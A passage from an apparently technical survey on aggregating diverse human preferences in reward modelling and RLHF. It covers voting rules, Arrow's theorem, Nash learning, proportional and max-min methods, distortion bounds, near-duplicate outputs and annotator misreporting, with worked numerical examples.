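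The Copeland rule also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. This can hurt a minority that the Borda count would protect. In the earlier example of misreporting, suppose the two annotators really rank the outputs G > H > F. The other three still like F best, so the Copeland rule selects F, even though these two like it least. The Borda count selects G, which is everyone's first or second choice. If the two annotators were only pretending to dislike F, the Copeland rule would have prevented the manipulation. Someone who has only the reported rankings can't tell whether the two were pretending.

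Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a further obstacle, which is that their method needs far more annotators and data. They also acknowledge that it is identical to the standard fit on datasets with one label per comparison.

### Matching the spread of preferences

A language model can vary its replies, so developers don't have to choose a single winner. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if 60% of people prefer one of two replies, the model should produce that reply 60% of the time, which they call preference matching. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the population exactly, developers can achieve this by making each output's probability proportional to e^(score). The language model would then give the grant information 20% of the time.

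If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, as with the three camps, the same calculation produces D 40% of the time and A, B and C 20% each. Xiao and colleagues propose a stricter test for such cases, called group preference matching, which standard reward modelling fails. The test divides the annotators into groups whose preferences a Bradley–Terry model can represent, finds the matching probabilities for each group, and averages them in proportion to the groups' sizes. If each camp is a group, the resulting mixture produces A, B and C a third of the time each and never produces D.

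Xiao and colleagues suggest, as a practical approximation, using the share of annotators who rank each output first. But pooled comparisons don't contain that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among voting rules that award points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count and its equivalents can be calculated from pooled win rates alone. A developer who wanted first choices would have to collect them separately or keep each annotator's comparisons together.

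The result also seems to depend on how the developer groups the annotators, although Xiao and colleagues present it as unique. Suppose one annotator ranks three outputs A > B > C and another ranks them C > B > A. They split evenly on every pair, so if they are treated as one group, each output should appear a third of the time. If each annotator is a separate group, A and C should each appear half the time and B never.

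## How model fitting and optimisation change the target

Training can change the target after the judgements are collected, even if every annotator is sincere and well chosen. In practice, a reward model scores every output with the same parameters, so it only approximates the Borda count, and it compares whatever outputs a language model happened to generate. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the differences between the scores.

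### Overruling a unanimous preference

One way to build a reward model is to remove the final layer of a pretrained language model and use the numbers the remaining layers compute for each text as features. Training fits one weight for each feature, and an output's score is the weighted sum of its features. Because all outputs share these weights, the fitted model can rank a pair of outputs against the view of every annotator, which would never happen if each output's score could be fitted separately.

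Suppose the features are accuracy and clarity, each measured in points. Three annotators judge 201 pairs of replies. Two always choose the more accurate reply, and the third always chooses the clearer one.

| Number of pairs | First reply's lead in accuracy | First reply's lead in clarity | Annotators who prefer the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −1 | 2 of 3 |
| 100 | 2 | −1 | 2 of 3 |
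| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights for these choices are about 0.13 for accuracy and −0.48 for clarity. In the last pair, the reply that is better in both respects therefore scores 0.35 lower than the one nobody chose. The composite penalises clarity, although none of the three annotators considers it a fault.

This happens because two annotators pick the more accurate reply whether it leads by one point or two, so the vote is two to one in both large groups of pairs. A weighted sum can predict the same split for both groups only if accuracy has almost no weight. Only the first reply's lack of clarity is then left to explain why it wins. Other weights would rank the unanimous pair correctly, but they would fit the 200 disputed pairs less well.

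Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the problem extends well beyond the Bradley–Terry model. Their theorem covers any method that fits a linear reward by minimising a loss ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)), summed over all annotators and pairs. Suppose ℓ can fall below its value at zero, and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. Then there are outputs and annotators for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. Nearly all the usual losses meet these conditions. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect value in the published proof, but say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

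Every annotator ranks all the outputs, so the proof doesn't depend on uneven numbers of comparisons. Ge and colleagues start with three outputs on which two groups of annotators completely disagree, and work out which weights fit best. They then add a near-copy of each output. The copies barely affect the weights, so the researchers can shift one copy slightly in a direction that both groups like but the weights penalise.

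*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this using a simplified case with four outputs. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. The fit must then trade some comparisons off against others. Comparisons that are common or involve large feature differences influence this trade-off most, and a small feature difference may get no weight even when annotators are unanimous about it.

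More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their polynomial counterexample needs d(d + 1) + 2 outputs for degree d, so degree 10 takes 112 outputs, far fewer than a real reward model has to score. But the proofs only show that such cases exist, not how often ordinary data produce them.

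Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a fitted reward reverses a group's preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. For each trial they sampled 500 groups, converted the statements into 768 features and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. It reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71% of those on which only a majority did. Giving each statement its own free score would have ranked every unanimous pair correctly, so the 2.24% probably comes from sharing weights across statements. Some of the majority reversals would have happened even with free scores, because those follow the Borda count, which can go against a majority.

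Their own method adds a small correction to each output's score and requires the corrected scores to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. It chooses weights whose scores need little correction, then drops the corrections because new outputs don't have them. The resulting weights reversed only 0.44% of unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the other majority pairs. All these figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would rank new outputs.

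Taking majority votes before fitting would fix the accuracy and clarity example, but it doesn't work in general. Ge and colleagues proved that if scores must be linear, no rule that uses only majority preferences can always respect unanimity. They designed a different rule that always does. It builds the ranking from the top, and puts an output in the next position only if some set of weights can rank it there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that, for each annotator, some set of weights reproduces their ranking.

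Changing the data may be easier than changing the rule. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly across all directions in feature space and all involve differences of the same size. Developers could try to approximate this by choosing or reweighting pairs, though the fit can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. The effort matters most when there are few contributors, such as three written principles each treated as a voter, because they often all agree on a pair, while hundreds of people rarely do.

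Developers could also give the reward model richer features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that this reduces one kind of error and exposes another. Suppose three replies form a Condorcet cycle, each beating the next by two to one. If two of them have identical features, they must get the same score, and the model wrongly predicts an even split between them. If the features distinguish all three, the score gaps around the cycle must still add up to zero, but to match the votes they would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. In both cases the best prediction is an even split on every pair, so richer features change the source of the error but not its size.

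In tests on simulated data and on people's preferences about jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues found that richer features reduced the first kind of error and increased the second. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Richer features can't worsen a model's best possible fit to the same data, because the extra distinctions can go unused, so the intermediate optimum probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores.

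### Near-duplicate answers

A language model generating replies for annotators to compare may phrase one answer in five ways and another in only one. The fit treats each phrasing as a separate answer, which can change the order of the other outputs. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z and 90% prefer Y to Z. The table gives average win rates, assuming people split evenly between paraphrases of the same answer.

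| Outputs compared | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 0.60 | 0.65 | Y |
| The same, plus two paraphrases of Y | 0.60 | 0.575 | X |
| The same, plus two paraphrases of Z | 0.60 | 0.775 | Y |

Adding paraphrases of Y to the list hurts Y, because half of its comparisons are then against versions of itself, and it can expect to win only half of those. Adding paraphrases of Z helps Y by giving it more easy wins. Anyone who can add outputs to the list can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's preferences.

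Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, defined a requirement they call robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that, when an output is added within ε of an existing one, the scores of the two outputs differ by at most δ and no existing output's score changes by more than δ. They proved that the standard fit does not meet this requirement, even when the win rates in the data exactly match the population's.

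They also proved that a reweighted fit passes. Each output gets a weight w, which is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output on the list. The fit then multiplies the loss on each pair by both outputs' weights:

w(a) × w(b) × loss on the pair (a, b)

If X, Y and Z each started with a weight of one third, Y and its paraphrases would share Y's third, and Y would stay ahead of X. The proof also requires that large scores carry a small penalty and that win rates change only gradually as outputs become less similar.

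The guarantee depends on the quality of the distance measure. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method removes the need to find duplicates but requires deciding when two responses count as close. Replies recommending 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug might have nearly identical features even though every annotator strongly prefers one of them. The same advice in English and Malay might be far apart and count twice. The weights can also favour unusual answers, because an output with no neighbours is the closest one to a large region of the space, even if few people would want any answer from that region.

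The experimental support is still limited. Procaccia and colleagues generated answers to a single prompt, used language models as the annotators, and compared datasets with and without added near-duplicates. The duplicates affected the standard fit significantly more than the reweighted one.

### How optimisation amplifies a majority

Reinforcement learning then converts the scores into behaviour. As described earlier, it maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the policy's divergence from the base policy. At the best possible policy, a small shift of probability from one output to another can't improve this total, so the quantity

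r(y) − (1/β) log(policy(y) / base(y))

must be the same for every output y. Rearranging gives

policy(y) = base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer one reply and 45% prefer another. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Optimisation multiplies the ratio of the majority reply's base probability to the minority reply's by about e^(0.20β), or exactly (55/45)^β. If the base policy produces both replies equally often, the majority's reply gets a share of 55^β / (55^β + 45^β) between the two.

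| β | Annotators split 55 to 45 | Annotators split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | 99.97% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split only if the base policy produces both replies equally often. With the same base policy, at β = 20 it gives the reply preferred by a narrow majority almost every time. If the base policy instead produced the majority's reply only 10% of the time, optimisation would raise that share to just 12% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 20.

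Developers typically optimise much harder than this. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that RLHF and direct preference optimisation raise population preferences to the 10th or 100th power. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) At the 100th power, the reply that 45% of people prefer would appear about once in 500 million responses. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its exact size.

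Majority voting before the fit makes this worse. It discards the size of the majority, so the score gap grows as large as the training allows, and even a small β makes the model favour the majority heavily. Developers may also sample at a low temperature when they deploy the model, which sharpens the probabilities again.

Amplification is useful if the 45% made a mistake, for instance about a drug dose, but not if the split reflects taste or values. The formula treats both kinds of disagreement the same way.

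### Evidence of narrowing

Studies of trained models have found effects in the direction the formula predicts. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for representing several sides of an argument, summarises studies from 2023 to 2025 that found RLHF concentrates probability on a few answers to survey questions and reduces the diversity of outputs across tasks. People who write with such models also produce more similar texts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that replies from 21 models varied much less than people's preferences, which fits this pattern, though the original training text may also have narrowed the replies.

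*What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026) found that one-sided training after the base model stage narrows a model's default answers and also makes the model harder to steer towards other perspectives through the prompt. A user who asks for a suppressed view is therefore less likely to recover it, which harms the people who hold that view more than an unwelcome default alone would. The formula alone doesn't predict the loss of steerability, because it treats each prompt separately, and a request for a minority view is a different prompt. A plausible explanation is that policies, like reward models, share parameters across prompts, so training against a view on one prompt also weakens it on others.

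### Keeping the original proportions

The simplest remedy is a smaller β, but this also weakens the improvements developers wanted from training, such as fewer harmful replies. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* rejects this remedy for that reason.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes changing the penalty instead, so that training produces the preference matching described earlier. The method rewards the policy's entropy, which is a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities. In the simplest form, training maximises

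average reward + entropy of the policy

The 55-to-45 split then stays the same regardless of the base policy, if the reward model fits the annotators' judgements. The method is meant only for prompts without a single correct answer.

Preference matching also has a problem with near-duplicates. If the minority's reply has two equally good phrasings and the majority's has one, the three texts have probabilities in the ratio 55 to 45 to 45, and the majority's answer appears only 38% of the time. Matching preferences between texts is therefore different from matching preferences between answers. Dropping the base policy also creates a practical problem, because the base policy keeps the text fluent. Nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, and rewarding entropy tends to spread the policy's probability over all of them unless their scores are extremely low.

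A compromise is to keep the base policy but control its influence separately. *Diverse Preference Learning* points out that the usual penalty uses one number to set both the weight of the base policy and the sharpness of the result. If training instead maximises

average reward + a × entropy + b × average log base(y)

the best policy is proportional to base(y)^(b/a) × e^(r(y)/a). The standard method sets a and b both to 1/β. With a = 1, the annotators' odds keep their original strength, and b determines how much the base policy shifts them.

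*What Is Lost in Post-Training* describes a more direct approach, in which developers specify a rough mix of perspectives for each prompt that calls for more than one view. Training then maximises reward while keeping the model's replies within a set tolerance of that mix. This limits how far optimisation can reduce a perspective that earns low rewards, and it does not apply to other prompts. But someone has to decide which prompts qualify, what counts as a perspective and how much of each to aim for. If the developers take the proportions from annotators' votes, that mix depends on the same choices about recruitment and weighting as any other composite target.

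A model can also include several views in one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to do this, aiming to cover the range of views that a society considers acceptable. A user who asks a contested question once would then see the minority's position, whereas a model that matches proportions would show it to only some users. However, listing the views doesn't preserve their proportions. If a reply gives one paragraph to a view held by 55% of people and another to a view held by 5%, the reader could think that the two groups are the same size.

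## Other rules for combining preferences, and models that keep people separate

Standard reward modelling can fail to give the highest score to an output that most people prefer to every alternative, and optimisation then amplifies whatever scores highly. Developers could combine preferences with a different rule, ask people for more information, or keep each person's preferences separate until the system has to answer someone. A theorem from 1950 limits what a different rule can achieve.

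### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He looked for a rule with these properties:

- It accepts any rankings that people submit and always returns a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
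- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule has all four. The Borda count lacks only independence. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, Y outranked X only because people had also compared both with Z.

Gârbacea cites Arrow's theorem in arguing that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral between values, but acknowledges that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly to reward learning. The theorem concerns rules that receive only rankings, which don't record how strongly people prefer one output to another. If developers knew everybody's utilities on a common scale, ranking outputs by average utility would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities. But pooled comparisons don't reveal average utility. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended this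 impossibility result to any continuous model of how people choose, and one of their proofs uses a version of Arrow's theorem.

A language model also needs only a policy, not a collective ranking. A policy can give several outputs some probability, which allows rules that Arrow didn't consider.

Real preferences may also be more orderly than the theorem allows for. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that how often a voting rule fails depends on how preferences are distributed. For example, if replies differ only in length, and each person likes a reply less the further it is from her ideal length, majority votes can't form a cycle. But few disagreements about a chatbot's replies involve only one quality.

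### Four alternatives

The table applies four alternatives to the earlier example of a chatbot for college applicants. In that example, 80% of users were richer students, and leaving out information about a grant was worth 1 to each of them. Including the information was worth 10 to each of the other users.

| Method | Data it needs | What it computes | How often the chatbot gives the information |
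|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Pooled win rates | A policy that no other policy beats in a vote | Never |
| Max-min | Scores for each group on a common scale | The policy that is best for the worst-off group | 9% of the time |
| Population-proportional alignment | Pooled win rates | Probabilities in proportion to each output's lowest win rate | 20% of the time |
| Average utility | Judgements linked to people or groups | The policy with the highest average | Always |

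The figures assume that people always choose what they prefer and that training doesn't have to keep the policy close to the base policy.

### Nash learning and Condorcet cycles

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues published in 2024, does not use scores. Its advantage is clearest when majority preferences form a cycle. Removing output D from the earlier example of three equal camps leaves the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever output is chosen, a majority would prefer a different one.

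The method treats the problem as a game like rock, paper, scissors. Two players each choose an output, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer her output minus the share who prefer her opponent's. A player who always chose A would lose to one who always chose C. If she chooses each output a third of the time, her expected payoff is zero whatever her opponent does. This mix is the game's equilibrium strategy, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Adding a paraphrase of A only splits A's third between the two phrasings, so near-duplicates don't distort the result as they can with fitted scores.

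When D is available, it beats each of the other outputs by two to one and gets all the probability. A maximal lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The method depends only on votes, not utility, so it chooses D even in the earlier case where every camp would have been better off with an even mixture of A, B and C. D wins two thirds of the votes against that mixture.

Nash learning also ignores the size of a majority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two replies, the policy always produces that reply, and a tiny change in opinion can make it switch to the other reply.

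They also note that an output can become less likely after gaining support. Suppose that two of five annotators rank the outputs A > B > C, and the other three rank them B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by three to two, so each output appears a third of the time. Then the last annotator moves A above B. A now beats B by four to one, which makes B a worse choice in the game. C becomes a better choice because it beats A. In the new equilibrium, C appears 60% of the time and A only 20%.

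### Protecting groups

Max-min methods are designed to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Developers sort annotators into groups, fit a reward model for each group, and choose the policy whose lowest group score is highest. If the chatbot gives the grant information with probability p, the average score is 1 − p for richer students and 10p for the others. The lower score is highest when the two are equal, at p = 1/11, or about 9%.

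That answer depends on how the developers set the groups' scales. If the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student instead of 10, they would receive it only about 0.1% of the time, because that chance would already make them as well off as everyone else. Comparisons also can't establish where each group's scale starts. Adding 5 to all the low-income students' values would change none of their choices, but they would then count as better off whatever the chatbot did, and the max-min policy would never give them the information.

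Shirali and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to argue against max-min. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Developers could still give disadvantaged groups larger weights. They could also apply max-min to each group's improvement over the base policy. That would cancel the unknown starting points, but it would also ignore how badly the base policy already served some groups.

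Kim and colleagues instead try to give each view a share of the outputs proportional to the number of people who hold it. Ideally, each output's probability would equal the share of people who rank it first. Pooled comparisons give only an upper limit on that share. Anyone who ranks output A first also prefers A to every rival, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate against any rival. The method makes each output's probability proportional to this upper limit.

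In the cycle without D, every output has a lowest win rate of one third, and the policy reproduces the camps' shares exactly. With D, the lowest win rates are one third for A, B and C and two thirds for D, which add up to 5/3. A, B and C then get 20% each and D gets 40%, although nobody ranks it first. Each camp's favourite still gets 60% of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that each camp's favourite always gets at least a certain fraction of its proportional share. This fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the lowest win rates, so developers can calculate it from the comparisons.

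The guarantee weakens as the number of outputs, M, grows, and no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of a proportional share in every case. Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because giving all the probability to a Condorcet winner leaves none for the outputs that other people like best. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves gradually between proportionality and majority rule.

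They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films chosen by standard reward learning to a random film 78% of the time, and those chosen by Nash learning 77% of the time. Both methods gave some people's favourite films zero probability. People preferred the proportional method's choices only 60% of the time, but it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. The methods differed much less when the researchers fine-tuned a language model on replies written for people with different levels of expertise. The proportional method gave the least-represented group 14% of its share, compared with 13% under direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the replies, so classification errors may have hidden some of the effect.

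### How much average utility a rule can lose

If the goal is average utility, researchers can compare rules by their distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define this as

highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve / average utility of the trained policy

in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the trained policy could provide only a fifth of the achievable utility.

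Their model assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the chance she chooses a over b is σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). The number η measures how sharply choices follow utility. With unlimited data but only one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about η for large η, even when the policy doesn't have to stay close to a base policy. Without that restriction its distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound.

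| η | Better output chosen when utilities differ by 0.1 | Better output chosen when utilities differ by 1 | Nash learning's distortion | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25 |

Distortion is worse when people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices carry information about strength of preference. Someone who barely prefers one reply will sometimes choose the other. If η is so large that even slight preferences produce the same choice every time, comparisons no longer distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

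The limit arises because no method can handle some populations well. Suppose η is 10 and there are many possible outputs. About 4.8% of people value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special output at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few people with strong preferences balance the many with weak ones, so every comparison splits evenly. The special output has an average utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other, but nothing in the data identifies it.

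Nash learning can't do worse than this because of the shape of the logistic curve. Gölz and colleagues show that one policy's win rate against another is never more than

½ + (η/4) × average utility of the first − (σ(η) − ½) × average utility of the second

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the second term is at least as large as the third. The highest average utility is therefore at most (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½) times the Nash policy's, which is equivalent to the bound above.

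The proof holds for any limit on how far the policy may move from the base policy. Standard reward learning has no such guarantee. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an output c that the base policy almost never produces, so training effectively chooses between a and b. Most people slightly prefer a, but a tiny minority strongly prefers b and gives it a few more wins against c, so b gets the higher score. The resulting loss grows exponentially with η. In this case, the compared outputs come from a different range than the trained policy's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard reward learning can be when the two ranges match.

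The choice of pairs can also matter on ordinary questions. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much people valued the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. On 306 of them, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, even though every answer still appeared. On 136, it could change the top answer.

Distortion measures the worst case, so a method with lower distortion won't necessarily do better on a typical dataset. Even the best possible guarantee allows serious losses. If the grant example's values are divided by 10 to fit the 0-to-1 scale and η is 10, omission wins about 58% of comparisons. Nash learning therefore never gives the information, and average utility is 0.08 instead of 0.20. This is a distortion of 2.5, well within the guarantee of 5. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover the errors that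 arise when a reward model shares parameters across outputs.

### Guarantees for every group

A policy that does reasonably well on average can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to systems that have some information about each user, such as age or occupation. Their method achieves Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound for every group on a chosen list, measured against the best single policy for that group.

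Separate training would be enough if each person belonged to only one group, but groups can overlap. A young woman who works from home, for example, belongs to three groups but receives only one reply. Training a policy for each combination of groups would quickly become impractical, since 20 groups allow over a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead maintain one policy and one weight per group. For each new annotator, they mix the policies of her groups according to their weights and ask her for one comparison. They then move those groups' policies towards the output she chose, and increase the weights of the groups whose policies would have done better than the mixture.

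The amount of data the method needs depends heavily on the size of the smallest group and only slightly on the number of groups. If the smallest group is 1% of the population, the method needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as it would if that group were 10%. Developers can reduce this number by taking one output in each comparison from the current policy, so that they don't collect judgements on outputs it would never produce.

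The guarantee becomes much stronger if a group's members agree. When they share a favourite output and the policy is allowed to produce it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the grant example, a chatbot that knew each student's family income would therefore learn to give the information to low-income students. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the original bound can't be improved.

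Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison from each person and to measure the results. With the method, the worst-off of six overlapping groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so for the worst-off group, Nash learning was worse than no training. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, partly because the groups' preferences differed, so groups chosen without that knowledge might benefit less.

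### What richer questions reveal

The limit on distortion assumes that each person answers one pairwise question. Asking each person to pick the best of three outputs instead can reveal differences between populations that pairwise answers miss. Suppose half of the annotators in one population rank three outputs A > B > C and the other half rank them C > B > A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations. But when asked for the best of the three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second population does.

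With three outputs, best-of-three choices and pairwise comparisons together determine how common every ranking is. The people who prefer A to B are those who rank A first, plus those who rank the outputs C > A > B. The share with that last ranking is therefore

share who prefer A to B − share who pick A as the best of three

and similar subtractions give the other five. This works even if different people answer the two kinds of question, provided that they come from the same population, have definite rankings and answer without mistakes. Two linked comparisons from each person are just as informative, because anyone who chooses A over B and A over C must rank A first.

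The calculation doesn't extend to four outputs. Four outputs can be ranked in 24 ways, so developers would have to estimate 23 independent shares, but all the pairwise and best-of-three questions together provide only 14 numbers. They would need longer rankings from each person or further assumptions, such as that people fall into a few types. Even a complete set of rankings wouldn't show how strongly anyone prefers one output to another.

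Linked comparisons can provide some information about the strength of preferences if people choose inconsistently. Suppose the students in the grant example follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that omission wins about 58% of comparisons. If all students had the same preferences, about 34% would choose omission both times when asked twice. With the students' actual preferences, about 43% would, because the richer students choose it most of the time and the others almost never do. Shirali and colleagues use this excess to estimate how much people's utilities vary, and then correct direct preference optimisation for the variation. They don't need to ask anyone the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of answers from the same people can predict the repeated answers.

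In a small simulation with three types of user, the standard method favoured a compromise, while the corrected one favoured the outputs with the highest average utility. The correction is only approximate, and it uses the amount of variation but not its direction. Direction matters in the grant example because a few students have far more at stake than the rest. If annotators remembered their first answer, the variation would also look larger than it is.

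Shirali and colleagues describe a method that finds people's average utility exactly, provided developers can get one judgement from every type of person on every pair. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's odds of choosing a over b are e^(u(a) − u(b)), where u is that person's utility. If several people judge independently, the odds that they all choose a rather than all choose b are the product of their individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of their utility differences. Developers can therefore work out this sum from the unanimous judgements and divide it by the number of people to get the average difference.

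In a panel of four richer students and one low-income student, each richer student values omitting the information at 1 more than giving it, and the low-income student values omitting it at 10 less, for a total of −6. When all five happen to agree, they favour giving the information, the option with the higher total, about 400 times as often as omitting it. But they agree on only about 0.5% of occasions, and the method discards the rest. It also relies on occasions when all four richer students choose against their own preference. If they do so because they press the wrong key rather than because their preference is weak, the calculation is meaningless.

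Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges on the highest average utility must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can use all the data if they instead train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and relabel the pairs using those averages.

The researchers tested the unanimity method on a language model with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for the standard method. The reward model improved from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the researchers resampled each pair's simulated judgements until all three types agreed, which would be very expensive with real annotators.

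### Annotators who misreport

Asking for more information also gives people more opportunities to misrepresent it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, where at least three options can win. Under such a rule, unless one person always decides, someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. This happened with the Borda count in the earlier example, where two annotators falsely ranked the leading output last. An and Du stress that the theorem still applies to learned voting rules. They suggest that developers measure how often realistic groups of manipulators succeed and train the rule to resist them.

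Developers can remove any incentive for annotators to lie about their favourite output by choosing one annotator at random and producing her favourite. This rule, called random dictatorship, also gives every view its proportional share, but it needs first choices, which pairwise comparisons don't supply. Kim and colleagues' proportional method limits manipulation but doesn't prevent it. A group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2, so a group with a 20% share can't raise it above 60%. In the film data, the average gain from misreporting was 6.1 percentage points under standard reward learning, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional method that leaned slightly towards majority preferences.

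Another approach uses payments to discourage lying. In a well-known mechanism from auction theory, people report how much they value each option, and anyone whose report changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes everyone else. Suppose one annotator values reply F at 2 more than reply G, while two others together value G at 3 more than F. If everyone reports honestly, G wins. If the first annotator claims a difference of 10, F wins, but she pays 3 for a benefit worth 2 to her.

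*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same field of theory to annotation. Each annotator divides 100% among the possible answers according to how much she likes them, rather than choosing one. The researchers assume that she wants the combined opinion to be close to her own and dislikes costs, and they set the costs so that an honest report is her best strategy.

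Such a mechanism would be hard to use with contractors, who expect to be paid and may not care how the finished model behaves. It makes more sense for users or organisations with a stake in the outcome, but developers would still need to know how much money that stake is worth to each participant. Honest reports can also be unstable, like the PRISM ratings that varied from one occasion to another, and payments can't reveal a settled preference that someone doesn't have.

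### Keeping several reward models

Developers can also put off combining preferences. One way is to train an ensemble of reward models so that, for every pair of outputs, the share of models that score the first one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the cycle of A, B and C, three equally weighted models, one for each camp, reproduce all the two-to-one splits, which a single score can't do. Developers could then train a policy on each model and use all three.

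An ensemble can be calibrated even if its models don't correspond to real people. In the two populations that split evenly on every pair, an ensemble of two opposed models and an ensemble of all six rankings would both be perfectly calibrated, but only the second would include models that rank B first. Developers need linked judgements or best-of-three choices to tell which ensemble represents their annotators.

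With linked judgements, they can build a reward model for each person. Few annotators supply enough comparisons to train one from scratch, so low-rank methods assume that people's preferences are different blends of the same few ingredients. The training first finds a small number of shared scoring functions, and then gives each person a weight on each function:

r(person, output) = w₁v₁(output) + w₂v₂(output) + … + w_K v_K(output)

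The shared functions are learned from everyone's comparisons, and only the K weights are personal. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, reports a 2025 finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that as few as ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. At least half the people in PRISM and in Community Alignment gave more than ten, so datasets with enough comparisons per person already exist. Where ten comparisons aren't available, Park and colleagues propose clustering similar users, as in the labelling experiments described earlier, and fitting one reward model per cluster.

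The shared functions limit which preferences the weights can express. If nobody in the original pool cared about religious observance, training will probably not find a function that measures it, and then no set of weights can represent a new user who does care. Some versions also require positive weights, but Freedman allows negative ones, so the model can represent a user who dislikes a quality that others like.

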